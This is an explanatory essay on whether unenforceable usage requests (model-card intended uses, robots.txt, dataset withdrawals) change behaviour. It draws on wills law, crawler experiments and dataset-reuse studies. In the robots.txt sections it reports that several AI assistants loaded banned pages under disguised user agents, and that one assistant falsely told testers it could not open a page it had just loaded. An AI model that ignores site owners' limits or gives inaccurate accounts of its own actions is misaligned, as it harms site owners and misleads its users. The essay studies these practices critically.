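# Do unenforceable usage requests change how released software, data and AI models get used?

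## What is an unenforceable usage request, and how could one tell whether it works?

A usage request is a statement by someone who releases a work about how they want others to use it or not use it. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors not to access certain pages. Researchers who release a dataset sometimes ask that nobody use it commercially, some programmers attach ethical conditions to free software, and AI developers describe a model's intended uses. Such requests are often unenforceable, because the person asking has no practical way to make anyone comply. A request may still change what people do, but widespread compliance doesn't show that it did, because people might have acted the same way without it.

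One example of a usage request comes from Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Ai2 publishes open-weight models, which are AI models whose learned parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run. Each one comes with a model card, a document that describes the model and often states what its developer does and doesn't intend it for. The "License" entry on the card for *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct* has two sentences. One puts the model under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence (an owner's legal permission stating what others may do with a work, and on what conditions). The other describes the model as "intended for research and educational use" in accordance with Ai2's Responsible Use Guidelines. The page showed 54,095 downloads in the preceding month.

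Suppose a debt-collection firm downloads the model and has it write letters to debtors, which is neither research nor education. The licence, reproduced in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0*, still gives the firm perpetual, worldwide, free and irrevocable permission under copyright to copy and adapt the work. Anyone who passes the work on must include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the attribution notices, but no condition restricts the purpose for which the work is used. Ai2 can complain in public, object if the firm trades on Ai2's name (the licence doesn't cover trademarks), and release its next model on stricter terms. It can't withdraw the permission or recall the weights from the firm's computers.

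*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Ai2 could not treat the second sentence on the card as a binding condition. The paper considers use policies attached to Apache-licensed models in general and concludes that the licence leaves "no doctrinal room" for limits on use. It adds that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that sit behind a hyperlink and that users had no real notice of. The paper also cites section 9 of the licence as showing that users need not accept anything, which looks weak because that section deals with warranties that redistributors may choose to offer. The argument holds well enough without section 9, because the licence's grant is broad and its list of redistribution conditions is short.

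Ai2 has more control over the use of its own servers. Its *Terms and Conditions of Use* (2024) require anyone who uses its websites and hosted AI services to accept the same Responsible Use Guidelines, and allow Ai2 to suspend a user without notice for breaking them. Ai2 only asks people who download the weights to follow the guidelines. It had earlier planned to release its OLMo models under its own ImpACT licences, with permissions that depended on how risky each release was, but it chose Apache 2.0 for the first OLMo weights.

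### "Precatory": a word from the law of wills

Lawyers would call the second sentence on the Olmo card precatory, meaning that it expresses a wish but creates no legal duty. The word comes from disputes over wills, where courts have been deciding for three centuries what to do when the deceased "wishes" or "requests" something of an heir.

Courts at first mostly treated a wish in a will as an order. The law professor Frank Schiavo, in *The Use of "Request," "Wish", "Desire"*, describes an English case of 1739, *Harding v Glyn*, in which a man left his house and belongings to his wife and "did desire her" to give them, at or before her death, to his deserving relations. She left them to other people. The court decided that the husband's desire had created a trust, a legally enforceable arrangement in which one person holds property for someone else's benefit, and awarded the property to his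 next of kin. In 1892 a Pennsylvania court traced this habit back to Rome, where an heir became personally liable for the dead person's debts and in return could choose whether to pay any legacies. People making wills could therefore only plead with their heirs, until judges eventually began to enforce the pleas.

From about the mid-nineteenth century, courts in England and the United States looked less at the particular word a testator used and more at what the testator meant. Lord Justice Lindley said in 1884 that he was "very glad to see that the current is changed."

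The Supreme Court of California's *Estate of Collias* (1951) shows the later approach. Chris Collias left the remainder of his estate to his nephew Argirios, and added that it was his "desire and wish" that Argirios give half of it to a relative in Greece, to share among the family there. Three of the relatives sued for that half and lost. Under California law, later words could reduce an outright gift only if they were as clear as the gift itself, and "desire and wish" were not clear enough. The relatives had a decent counter-argument, because Argirios was also the executor, the person who carries out the will, and courts read a wish addressed to an executor as a command. The majority answered that the uncle had addressed him as an heir. One judge dissented, convinced that the uncle had meant Argirios to keep only half for himself and, as executor, to pass the other half on to the relatives.

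Courts have mostly, but not entirely, stopped turning wishes into duties. *Precatory Language*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a woman who "would like" her house sold to her cousin. That is probably just a wish, but if she also names a price, a court may decide that she meant it to be binding. Schiavo also found a will in which a sawmill owner "suggested" that his trustees sell the mill to a company formed by his employees. Washington's supreme court held five to four in 1931 that the suggestion bound the trustees. In 1932, with only one judge replaced, it held six to three that it didn't.

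The law of wills doesn't govern software licences, so the parallel with Olmo is only an analogy, but both cases involve an unconditional gift followed by a hope about what the recipient will do with it. The California court settled what Argirios owed his relatives, but he was still free to send half the money to Greece. We can't learn from a court ruling how often people in his position do so.

### Why a request can lack force

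A request may be unenforceable because nobody has a legal duty to follow it. This is probably the easiest reason to recognise, since it usually shows in the wording. In 2020 the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset of small pictures, withdrew it because it contained derogatory labels and offensive images. In a statement that the technology site TNW (2020) reproduced, they asked the research community to "refrain from using it in future and also delete any existing copies". This was only a plea, so anyone who kept a copy broke no promise.

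In other cases there is a duty, at least on paper, but nobody can see a breach. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover its Gemma family of open-weight models, state that users "must not" use the models for anything on a separate list of prohibited uses. Whether or not such terms would stand up in court when applied to model weights, Google has no way of knowing what someone asks a model running on a private laptop, because the user sends nothing back to Google. Chae and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models often lack practical means to monitor or detect use, whereas a company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor the traffic.

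A licence can also go unenforced when the breach is public. For example, a developer working under a pseudonym might modify a model for a purpose that its licence forbids and openly advertise the result. The original developer may not know whom to sue or in which country. A lone programmer who finds a large company ignoring a licence can't afford to sue.

A request is "precatory" only if it creates no legal duty. Other terms may create a duty but are unenforceable in practice because nobody can detect breaches or afford to act on them. Rewriting a precatory request as a licence clause supplies the missing duty, but it doesn't make breaches easier to detect or less expensive to act on.

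Google has gone the other way, replacing a binding duty with a request. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that the newest models in the family would come under Apache 2.0, and the card for Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* only "encouraged" developers to exercise caution and add suitable safeguards. The change probably makes no practical difference to a hobbyist with a laptop, since Google couldn't see a breach under either set of terms, but it may well affect how a company behaves if its lawyers read every licence.

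Unenforceable requests and permissive licences are now the norm for open-weight models. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, as of January 2026. Of these, 498 had some sort of model card, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy, a list of uses that the developer forbids or restricts. About 61% were under permissive licences such as Apache 2.0. Some requests also never reach the people they address. The Chinese company Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19% of the sample, but the model cards don't mention it.

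### Compliance is not effect

Suppose that 100 people download a model whose developer has asked them not to use it commercially, and 90 of them comply. The compliance rate, the share of users who act in accord with the request for whatever reason, is 90%. Now suppose that 85 of those 90 are students and hobbyists who would not have used the model commercially anyway. The request changed the behaviour of only the other five. Its effect, the difference between what users do and what they would have done without the request, is five percentage points.

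Only 15 people had any room to change, and the request moved a third of them, so an effect of five points need not mean the request failed. Let *c₁* be the share who act as asked when there is a request, and *c₀* the share who would do so without one. The effect is *c₁ − c₀*, and the effect among those who could have changed is (*c₁ − c₀*) / (1 − *c₀*), here 0.05 / 0.15. The first figure measures how much use changed overall, and the second is a better guide to how persuasive the request was.

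A request with a low compliance rate can have a larger effect than one with a high rate. If 40 out of 100 users comply and 10 would have done so without the request, the effect is 30 percentage points. If 90 comply but 85 would have done so anyway, the effect is only five points. The effect can also be negative, for instance if a list of forbidden uses gives someone the idea of trying one. Because it is a net figure, an effect of five points might mean that the request led seven people to comply and irritated two others into doing the opposite.

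The measured compliance rate also depends on whether one counts users or uses. If 99 people each use a model ten times as asked, and one operator runs it a million times for a forbidden purpose, compliance is 99% by user but about 0.1% by use. For a request meant to prevent harm, the rate by use usually matters more.

### How measurements go wrong

It is easy here to credit a request with compliance that would have happened anyway, and I suspect this is the most common mistake in most fields.

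The Gemma 4 model card lists intended uses including chatbots, text summaries, marketing copy, language lessons and research, and Google DeepMind adds that the list isn't comprehensive. Nearly any ordinary user would follow a list that broad without having read it. Almost everybody also complies with requests not to build weapons, but would have done so without being asked.

Violators who keep their use private also inflate the measured compliance rate. Gemma 4 31B was downloaded 803,209 times in a month, but download counts don't show how people used the model. To find out, researchers have to look for public traces such as papers, shared code and product announcements, which people ignoring a request have a reason not to leave. Suppose 70 of 100 users comply and 30 don't, and that half of the compliant users but only a tenth of the violators publish something about their work. An observer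 would find 35 compliant users and three violators, and would report 92% compliance when the true rate is 70%.

People who avoid a model because of the request also distort the count, but in a less predictable direction. A hospital's lawyers might read "research and educational use", wonder whether a study involving patients qualifies, and choose another model to be safe. Suppose a model would have had 80 permitted users and 20 forbidden ones, and 30 of the permitted users stay away because of the request while all 20 forbidden users remain. Compliance among the remaining 70 people is 71%, down from 80%, although nobody new has started to misuse the model. If would-be violators leave instead, compliance among the remaining users rises, as it would if violators had stayed and begun to comply. The developer may be content to see them leave, but they may simply have switched to another model.

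A good test therefore needs a comparison without the request. Ideally, a developer would show the request to a random half of visitors to a download page and then follow both halves, including those who leave without downloading. Comparing use before and after a request is weaker, because other things change too. For example, Google changed the terms between earlier Gemma models and Gemma 4, but Gemma 4 was also more capable, which would attract different users under any licence.

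The test must also rely on observed behaviour rather than self-reports. People who ignored a request have a motive to say they honoured it, and people who never read it can truthfully report that they complied.

Nobody seems to have managed both for open-weight models. Chae and colleagues leave the question of whether such documents reduce misuse to future work. They suggest comparing misuse rates over time across models with more and less complete documentation, and running controlled experiments on developers, but concede that causal links would be hard to establish. One reason is that, in their data, how much a model card contains about safety depends largely on which company wrote it and hardly at all on how popular the model is. Comparing well-documented and poorly documented models would therefore largely mean comparing companies. Robots.txt is easier to study because a website owner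 can change the file and then check the server's log to see which automated visitors responded to the change.

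## How often do web crawlers obey robots.txt?

Whether a program obeys robots.txt depends mostly on what kind of program it is. Crawlers, which collect web pages on their own schedule, usually obey it when a large AI company runs them under its own name. User-triggered fetchers, which load a page when someone asks an AI assistant something, often don't. In the tests described below, the share of programs that obeyed ranged from one in 23 to seven in nine, largely because the tests covered different programs.

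### How the file works

Robots.txt is a plain text file that a website's owner puts at a fixed address, so that automated visitors know where to look for it. Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed it in 1994, when badly behaved crawlers could overload a server. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, turned the proposal into a formal standard called RFC 9309. A short file might look like this:

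```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Allow: /drafts/finished/
```

OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot are crawlers that collect training data. The first group of lines is a request for both to stay away from the whole site, which the single slash stands for. The second group, marked with an asterisk, applies to every other crawler and puts the drafts folder off limits, except for the finished drafts.

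A crawler that follows the standard requests robots.txt first and looks for a group of rules under its own name. If it finds one, it follows that group and ignores the general one, which site owners may not expect. If the owner of this site relaxed GPTBot's rule to cover only a folder of photos, GPTBot could read all the drafts, because the rule about drafts applies only to crawlers that have no group of their own. When two rules in a group conflict, the crawler follows the one with the longer path. A crawler may treat a site with no robots.txt as entirely open, but if the server fails while the crawler is requesting the file, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed. It also shouldn't rely on a stored copy for more than 24 hours, so a new rule can take a day to take effect.

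The robots.txt standard isn't legally binding, and the file can't stop a program from loading a page. Programs send a name, called a user agent, with each request, but their operators can choose any name, including that of an ordinary browser.

Many large sites now have robots.txt rules that name AI crawlers. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found that almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular websites had rules for GPTBot in July 2025. Owners of small sites often don't know that they can ask crawlers to stay away. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Once they had learned about it, 75% said they would want to keep AI crawlers out. The researchers also looked at 293 artists' sites on Squarespace, a website builder that lets owners add the rules by pressing one button, and found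 that only 17% had done so.

### Two websites that told every AI crawler to stay out

Liu and colleagues built two small websites with text, images and links to see which crawlers obey robots.txt. One site's robots.txt file banned all crawlers with an asterisk, and the other's banned AI crawlers individually by name. The researchers linked to both sites from their own pages and recorded every request the sites received over six months, from September 2024 to March 2025.

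Nine AI crawlers visited, and seven obeyed robots.txt: GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Amazonbot, Applebot, Meta's training crawler, OpenAI's search crawler, and the crawler of Common Crawl, whose archive of the web many AI developers use. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but collected pages anyway. ChatGPT-User, which loads pages for people using ChatGPT, visited once without reading the file. The researchers couldn't explain that visit, since they hadn't asked ChatGPT anything.

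Both sites banned AI crawlers, so the experiment had no comparison group, and seven out of nine is a compliance rate rather than a measure of the ban's effect. The logs still provide some evidence of an effect. If a crawler requests robots.txt, finds a ban and leaves without loading a page, the ban is the most likely reason. But the crawler might not have loaded a page anyway, since some crawlers evidently check the file routinely. TollBit, a company that monitors AI traffic for publishers, ran a test site that banned no crawlers and saw OpenAI's search crawler request robots.txt repeatedly at times when nobody was running a test.

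The sample is also small. Only nine of the 21 real AI crawlers on the researchers' list visited the two websites, and a crawler posing as an ordinary browser would not have been counted as an AI crawler. The sites were small and had nothing valuable on them, so a company might respect a ban there and still ignore one on a newspaper's archive.

Operators' promises were a good guide to what their crawlers did. For six of the seven obedient crawlers, the operator had stated in its documentation that the crawler would respect robots.txt. ByteDance had published no such promise for Bytespider.

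By contrast, small developers' crawlers rarely obeyed robots.txt. Outside developers can build add-ons to ChatGPT, known as GPT apps, and some of these load web pages through the developer's own servers. In November 2024 Liu and colleagues asked each of the 5,000 most popular apps to open a page on the researchers' test sites, and traced the requests to 23 distinct third-party fetchers. Only one read robots.txt and obeyed it. Another tried to read it but had a bug, one skipped it most of the time, and the other 20 never requested it. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products both read the file and obeyed it.

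Those 20 fetchers never checked robots.txt, so it would be a bit misleading to say they defied the request. A developer can load a web page with a few lines of code, but checking robots.txt first takes extra lines that the developer has to know about and bother to write. Bytespider was the only program in either part of the study that the researchers caught reading a ban and ignoring it. For most of the small tools, the problem was more like the one with Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, which is easy to miss because the model cards don't mention it.

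Server logs can't show whether some robots.txt rules are obeyed. For example, a site owner can ban "Google-Extended" to ask Google not to use the site's pages to train AI. No crawler has that name. Google's ordinary crawler still loads the pages for Google's search index, and the ban covers only what Google does with them afterwards. The log would look the same whether or not Google complied, so the owner is in much the same position as a developer who wonders how people are using downloaded model weights.

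### Twelve assistants and a hidden number

Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* describes a smaller experiment with a better comparison. The testers gave each of 12 AI assistants two web addresses that nobody else knew. The two pages matched, but robots.txt allowed access to one and banned access to the other. The testers pasted each address into the chat window and asked for a summary and a reference number printed on the page. An assistant that returned the right number must have loaded the page, and the server's log provided a second check.

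ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity loaded the permitted page but not the banned one. The ban very likely explains the difference, because the two pages were otherwise alike. The other nine assistants loaded the banned page: Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, Mistral, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen, ERNIE and Kimi.

Several of the nine were also hard to recognise. Grok's requests came from 17 internet addresses in countries including France, Mexico and Brazil, all labelled as an ordinary browser on a Mac. Some of Kimi's were labelled as coming from a version of Windows that doesn't exist. Copilot's came through an outside scraping company, Diffbot, and looked like ordinary traffic from Chrome on Linux. According to TollBit, Diffbot's stated policy in 2025 was to respect robots.txt fully.

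These disguises would mislead a site owner who counted only the visitors that gave their real names. Four of the 12 assistants did. Three of those obeyed robots.txt and the fourth, Mistral, did not, so the owner would conclude that 75% of AI assistants obey, when only 25% of those tested did. Asking the assistants wouldn't have helped. Perplexity told the testers that it couldn't open a page, although the log showed that it had just loaded it.

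The test has limits, most of which Search Engine World admits. It covered one website and one round of questions, so an assistant that obeys half the time would have passed or failed by luck. The count of three in 12 also gives Kimi as much weight as ChatGPT, which had about 60% of the chatbot market in August 2025, according to a figure TollBit cites. If ChatGPT always complied, as it did in this test, most page loads by AI assistants would comply even though most assistants don't, but TollBit's logs suggest that ChatGPT doesn't always comply.

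### What TollBit's logs add

TollBit publishes regular reports on AI traffic across the sites of the publishers it works with, which gives it far more data than anyone testing a website or two. But it also sells a paywall for bots to publishers and licensed access to articles to AI companies, and both are more attractive if robots.txt doesn't work. That is a reason to look closely at how it counts, though it doesn't make the counts wrong. TollBit treats any request for a banned page as a bypass, even if the bot's operator has said openly that it doesn't think the ban applies (PPC Land, 2026).

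TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) put the share of bots ignoring robots.txt at 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 and 12.9% in the first quarter of 2025. Later figures come from Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (for late 2025) and PPC Land (for 2026). The figures don't all measure the same thing, so the steep rise and later fall they appear to show may not be real.

| Period | Figure | Share of what | Reported by |
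|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 3.3% | Requests by AI bots | TollBit |
| January–March 2025 | 12.9% | "Bots" | TollBit |
| April–June 2025 | 13.26% | Requests by AI bots | TollBit |
| October–December 2025 | 30% | Page loads by AI bots | Digiday |
| January–June 2026 | About 15% | AI page fetchers on European sites | PPC Land |

TollBit appears to calculate its 2025 figures by dividing the number of bypasses by all requests from AI bots, including requests for pages with no ban. A bot that obeys a ban never requests the page, so the total doesn't count the times bots obeyed. None of the figures above is the share of bans that bots broke.

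TollBit measures bypasses as a share of the requests AI bots make, so its figure can rise when publishers put more pages off limits, even if bots obey the same share of bans. Suppose bots want 1,000 pages, 400 of which are off limits, and they obey three bans out of four. They skip 300 pages and make 700 requests, 100 of which are bypasses, so the figure is 14%. If publishers put another 200 pages off limits and the bots still obey three bans out of four, they make 550 requests, 150 of which are bypasses, and the figure rises to 27%.

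New bans probably don't explain the jump at the start of 2025, however, because most of TollBit's publishers had already banned the best-known bots by then, according to the company. A change in the kinds of bots visiting may explain some of the later rise. According to Digiday, training crawls fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while requests by programs that fetch pages to answer users' questions rose by about 33% and those by AI search crawlers by about 59%. If training crawlers are the most obedient, this shift would raise the overall bypass rate even if no individual bot behaved differently. But even if every bypass came from the fastest-growing kind of bot, the shift could have multiplied the rate by at most 1.59/0.85, or about 1.9, from 13% to about 25%. The rest of the rise to 30% must have other causes, such as more bans, worse behaviour, or a changing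 mix of bots within each kind.

ChatGPT-User stands out in the late 2025 data, with Digiday reporting that 42% of its page loads were on sites that had explicitly banned it. This is hard to reconcile with the two experiments, in which ChatGPT obeyed robots.txt whenever the testers asked it to open a banned page. OpenAI may handle some kinds of request differently, or may have changed its practice between the tests and TollBit's count. Other programs can also identify themselves as ChatGPT-User. TollBit's percentages are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

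The 15% figure for early 2026 covers Europe only and seems to count fetchers where the earlier figures counted requests, so it doesn't mean that bypassing had halved. PPC Land also reports that ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and YouBot (the crawler of the search engine You.com) each reached banned pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them. Newer bots looked better, but Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, had few bans to break because only 9% of European sites had banned it.

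TollBit says it also can't count bypasses by some new AI browsers, because they are indistinguishable from people in a site's logs. AI systems therefore load more banned pages than TollBit reports, unless many of the bots it does identify are impostors.

Organisations with nothing to sell have also complained. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, a survey of institutions with online cultural collections, found that robots.txt was not currently effective at stopping bots from overwhelming those collections. This is weak evidence about bots in general, because institutions notice bots that knock their sites offline but have no reason to notice those that read robots.txt and leave.

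Regional differences in TollBit's data for mid-2025 are weak evidence that bans reduce the number of visits. Only 13.5% of its Asia-Pacific sites had banned GPTBot, against 52.5% of its American sites, and the Asia-Pacific sites received more than three times as many AI requests on average. TollBit thinks the shortage of bans is probably one reason. European sites were also slightly less likely than American ones to ban GPTBot, at 45.8%, but they received 27% fewer AI requests, so something other than robots.txt clearly matters too, perhaps the language of the sites or what they publish.

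### Does a ban apply when a person asked for the page?

The operators do not consider much of the bypassing that TollBit counts to be a violation. OpenAI states in its documentation that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because it loads pages in response to users' questions. Perplexity takes the same position on its fetcher, and Google says in its documentation that user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Meta had already reserved the right to bypass robots.txt for fetches that users initiate. Anthropic, by contrast, states that all three of its bots, including Claude-User, respect robots.txt.

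In mid-2025, TollBit still listed OpenAI as a company that let site owners ban any of its bots. On 9 December 2025, according to PPC Land, OpenAI deleted from its documentation the promise that ChatGPT-User would obey robots.txt. Site owners who had relied on that promise had no say, because OpenAI had no obligation to them. Google added Google-Agent to its list of user-triggered fetchers in March 2026.

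The best argument for exempting assistants from robots.txt is that an assistant asked to open a page and translate it is doing much the same job as a browser. Chrome doesn't check robots.txt when someone types in an address, and hardly anybody thinks it should. Koster's proposal was aimed at crawlers that swept through whole sites, whereas loading one page for one reader puts little strain on a server. If assistants had to obey robots.txt, a site owner could let people read a public page but stop them from choosing the software they read it with.

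Site owners can reply that a ban on ChatGPT-User names the exact program, so their wishes are clear. They also have a financial reason for the ban, because people who read a chatbot's summary of an article usually don't see the adverts beside it. TollBit calculated in 2025 that AI applications loaded 135 pages in real time for every visitor they sent to a publisher.

The comparison with a browser is also inaccurate in some ways. When TollBit tested ChatGPT with a page whose contents changed every second, ChatGPT gave different users the same stored copy for about 30 minutes, whereas a browser doesn't fetch a page for one person and then show it to others. People also often ask a question and let the assistant choose which pages to load. The assistant then acts more like a search engine, which is expected to obey robots.txt, than like a browser.

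The exemption is therefore most convincing when a user supplies the address, as the testers did in the Search Engine World experiment, where nine assistants loaded the banned page. It doesn't justify the disguises, though. A company that believes its assistant is entitled to load a page on a user's behalf can say so in the user agent, as Mistral did, and has no need to make one request look like many requests from different Mac users.

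It is practical for an AI assistant to obey robots.txt when it fetches pages for users. TollBit observed Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, checking robots.txt before it loaded a test page for a user. When a site has banned the fetcher, Anthropic's customers may get a worse answer or none, and a rival assistant that ignores the ban will look more capable to someone who doesn't know why.

Despite this dispute, loading a page against a ban that names the program counts as non-compliance, even if the operator has a good argument for it. It still makes sense to report crawlers and user-triggered fetchers separately. Robots.txt gives site owners a fair chance of keeping articles out of training data, at least with the large companies that identify their crawlers. It is unlikely to stop chatbots from summarising those articles, and owners who want to prevent that may have to block the fetchers at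 the network level.

### What a ban costs the site that makes it

A ban that crawlers obey can hurt the site owner. OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, collects pages that ChatGPT can later show in search answers, and OpenAI says a site that bans it won't appear in those answers except as a plain link. Even if the owner also bans ChatGPT-User, OpenAI may still load the site's pages when a user asks about them, so the owner can lose publicity without keeping OpenAI off the site.

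According to PPC Land, researchers at Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School found that news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of using robots.txt to block AI crawlers. The drop appeared in browsing data from a panel of people, so it did not come only from fewer bot visits.

If the bans caused that loss, some AI companies must have obeyed them, because a ban that everyone ignored would not have affected readership. The loss would then be evidence from outside the server logs that robots.txt has an effect.

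A loss of 7% is hard to explain, however. TollBit found that AI applications supplied only 0.102% of the visitors who reached its publishers' sites from elsewhere in the second quarter of 2025, so losing all of those clicks would reduce traffic by far less than 7%. Perhaps people who see a newspaper named in a chatbot's answer often visit its website later without clicking the link, in which case clicks understate how much traffic AI answers bring. Or perhaps the publishers that banned AI crawlers were also making other changes, such as tightening their paywalls, or were already losing readers faster than the rest. The 7% is better treated as a sign that blocking may reduce traffic than as an estimate of how much.

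A publisher may have a reason to withdraw its robots.txt request even if crawlers are obeying it. Liu and colleagues found that a small but noticeable number of popular sites had recently lifted their bans on AI crawlers. They thought the likely reason was that some of the owners had signed licensing deals with AI companies.

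## Do people who reuse datasets respect the wishes of those who released them?

A website owner who changes robots.txt can expect crawlers that comply with it to read the new version within about a day. Researchers who release a dataset have no similar way to reach people who have already downloaded it. Those people may have cleaned the data, republished it under another name or trained a model on it, and they have little reason to revisit the original web page.

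People often keep using a dataset after its creators withdraw it, usually through copies and cleaned-up versions. Restrictions on commercial use appear to have little effect on models trained on the data. Giving credit takes almost no effort, but many papers credit whoever repackaged a dataset instead of the people who made it.

### Two datasets withdrawn without a request

In 2016 Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M, a set of about 10 million photographs for training face recognition systems. The same year, a team at Duke University released DukeMTMC, video of people on the university's campus for testing software that tracks people across cameras. In 2019 other researchers and journalists reported that the people in both datasets had not consented, and that companies tied to mass surveillance had used the data in research papers. The creators took both datasets offline that year.

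Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, counted how often researchers used the two datasets after they were withdrawn. Other people had built new datasets from both, which made the counting difficult. The team listed as many of these derived datasets as it could find, then used the search engine Semantic Scholar to find papers that cited an original or a derived version. It found about 1,400 papers for each original. Because some papers cite a dataset only to discuss it, one of the researchers read a fifth of the papers to see which data each had used. Including papers for a third dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, which had not been withdrawn, the study covered 946 papers.

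The sample contained 73 uses of DukeMTMC data and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M data in papers published in 2020. Multiplying by five gives roughly 365 and 270 uses in the full lists. The true totals are probably higher, because the team kept finding derived datasets that its lists had missed. But some of the research published in 2020 must have begun before the withdrawals.

All but one of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC went through a derived dataset, and 63 involved DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped images for testing whether software can recognise the same person in pictures from different cameras. That set was still free to download. For MS-Celeb-1M, 11 uses involved the original, 17 a derived dataset and 26 a model that somebody else had trained on the photographs. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) found, in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, that somebody had uploaded the original MS-Celeb-1M to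 Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data, less than two months after Microsoft removed it.

Both datasets were withdrawn without a request to stop using them, so these numbers aren't a compliance rate. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed its dataset "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in Duke's student newspaper, and the dataset's website disappeared. Someone who downloaded DukeMTMC-ReID in 2020 could easily have been unaware of the withdrawal. The numbers show what happens when creators remove data and say little.

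Some people who looked for copies of the two datasets knew about the privacy investigations. Peng and colleagues found five Reddit posts seeking copies, two of which mentioned or linked to the investigations. One student said that every paper on their thesis topic used DukeMTMC in some way, and that they were stuck without it.

The people who republished MS-Celeb-1M have less of an excuse. Microsoft's licence prohibited anyone from distributing the dataset or anything derived from it. They breached that licence on public web pages by posting six derived datasets that contained some or all of the original images.

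### Tiny Images, whose creators did ask

Luccioni and colleagues compared six datasets that their creators had withdrawn or altered. Only the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images told researchers to stop using the data and delete their copies, so it is the best test of an explicit request. Nobody seems to have counted how often it was used afterwards, as Peng and colleagues did for two of the others. Luccioni and colleagues report that Tiny Images still circulates widely, but their evidence is a handful of examples covering several datasets.

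Papers from one research area give some idea of how people reacted. A program trained to sort pictures into categories such as cats and lorries should detect when a picture fits none of them. Researchers can teach it to do this by also training it on many miscellaneous pictures, and Tiny Images was a common source of these.

- *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) switched to another collection, OpenImages, for its main experiments. It then reported results with Tiny Images in an appendix, so that readers could compare them with earlier work.
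- *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) cited ethical research practice and used 300K Random Images, a cleaned subset that earlier researchers had taken from Tiny Images.
- *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) made the same switch and also gave the withdrawal as its reason.

All three papers departed from normal practice in their field and gave the withdrawal as the reason. This is decent evidence that the withdrawal had some effect, and better evidence than a count of papers that don't use Tiny Images, since most of those would never have used it. It doesn't show how large the effect was, because researchers have to explain a change of method but can carry on as before without comment.

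None of the three complied fully, either. The 2022 paper used the withdrawn data, and the other two used part of it. The creators had considered cleaning the dataset but decided against it. In a statement that TNW reproduced, they explained that the pictures were so small that people could struggle to recognise their contents, so manual inspection couldn't guarantee the removal of every offensive one. A cleaned subset is probably much less offensive than the whole, but using one still doesn't comply with the creators' request.

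When creators withdraw a dataset, they often leave it unclear whether their reasons also cover datasets derived from it. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two small and constantly used image collections, were derived from Tiny Images, and Luccioni and colleagues note that both remain active. The paper that cited ethical research practice ran its experiments on both. Its authors may reasonably have thought that the request didn't apply to them.

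### Why researchers still use withdrawn faces

Researchers were still using withdrawn face and person data in 2025 and 2026. *MSConv* (2025) trained a face recognition system on MS1MV3, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M with 5.1 million images, and described it as widely used in recent years. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) compared methods on DukeMTMC because it was one of the two datasets used most in the reviewed works. The review mentioned that Duke had retracted the data and that some works still used it.

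*FunFace* (2026) is more revealing because it explains why it used withdrawn data. It reports results using data derived from MS-Celeb-1M "to enable fair comparison with prior work", acknowledges the withdrawal, promises not to redistribute the data and encourages others to use alternatives where they can. A new method is hard to judge unless it is tested on the same data as earlier ones, so each researcher who uses the withdrawn dataset for comparison gives later researchers the same reason to use it.

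Some researchers do without withdrawn datasets. *Dynamic Template Initialization for Part-Aware Person Re-ID* (2022) left out DukeMTMC-ReID because of the privacy concerns, and also left out another dataset that had disappeared from its website for reasons unknown to the researchers. *Instruct-ReID* (2023) reported checking that none of its datasets had been withdrawn. These examples show that researchers could work without the data, but a few papers on each side aren't enough to estimate what share of the field does so.

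Conferences can make it easier to comply. *About Datasets*, Kellenberger's page of guidance for conference authors, advises against using withdrawn datasets and forbids referees to demand comparisons on them. It still allows an author to argue that a fair comparison is impossible without them, which is essentially what *FunFace* argued. The code of ethics of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, makes an exception only for audits and critical assessment.

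Better substitutes would also make withdrawn data easier to avoid. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) found that recent artificial face datasets can match or beat CASIA-WebFace, a collection of real photographs, as training material. If that holds more widely, researchers who use substitutes will lose less accuracy, though their results will still be hard to compare with those in older papers.

Creators could also do more, since a clear request not to use a dataset takes only a few sentences. According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), they often withdraw a dataset without explaining why or telling people not to use it.

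### Products built on research data

Many dataset creators accept research use but object to commercial use. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) examined 238 papers that introduced datasets between 2021 and 2023. In 72 of them, about 30%, the creators chose a standard Creative Commons licence that prohibits commercial use. These licences set legal terms, though they are often unenforceable in practice.

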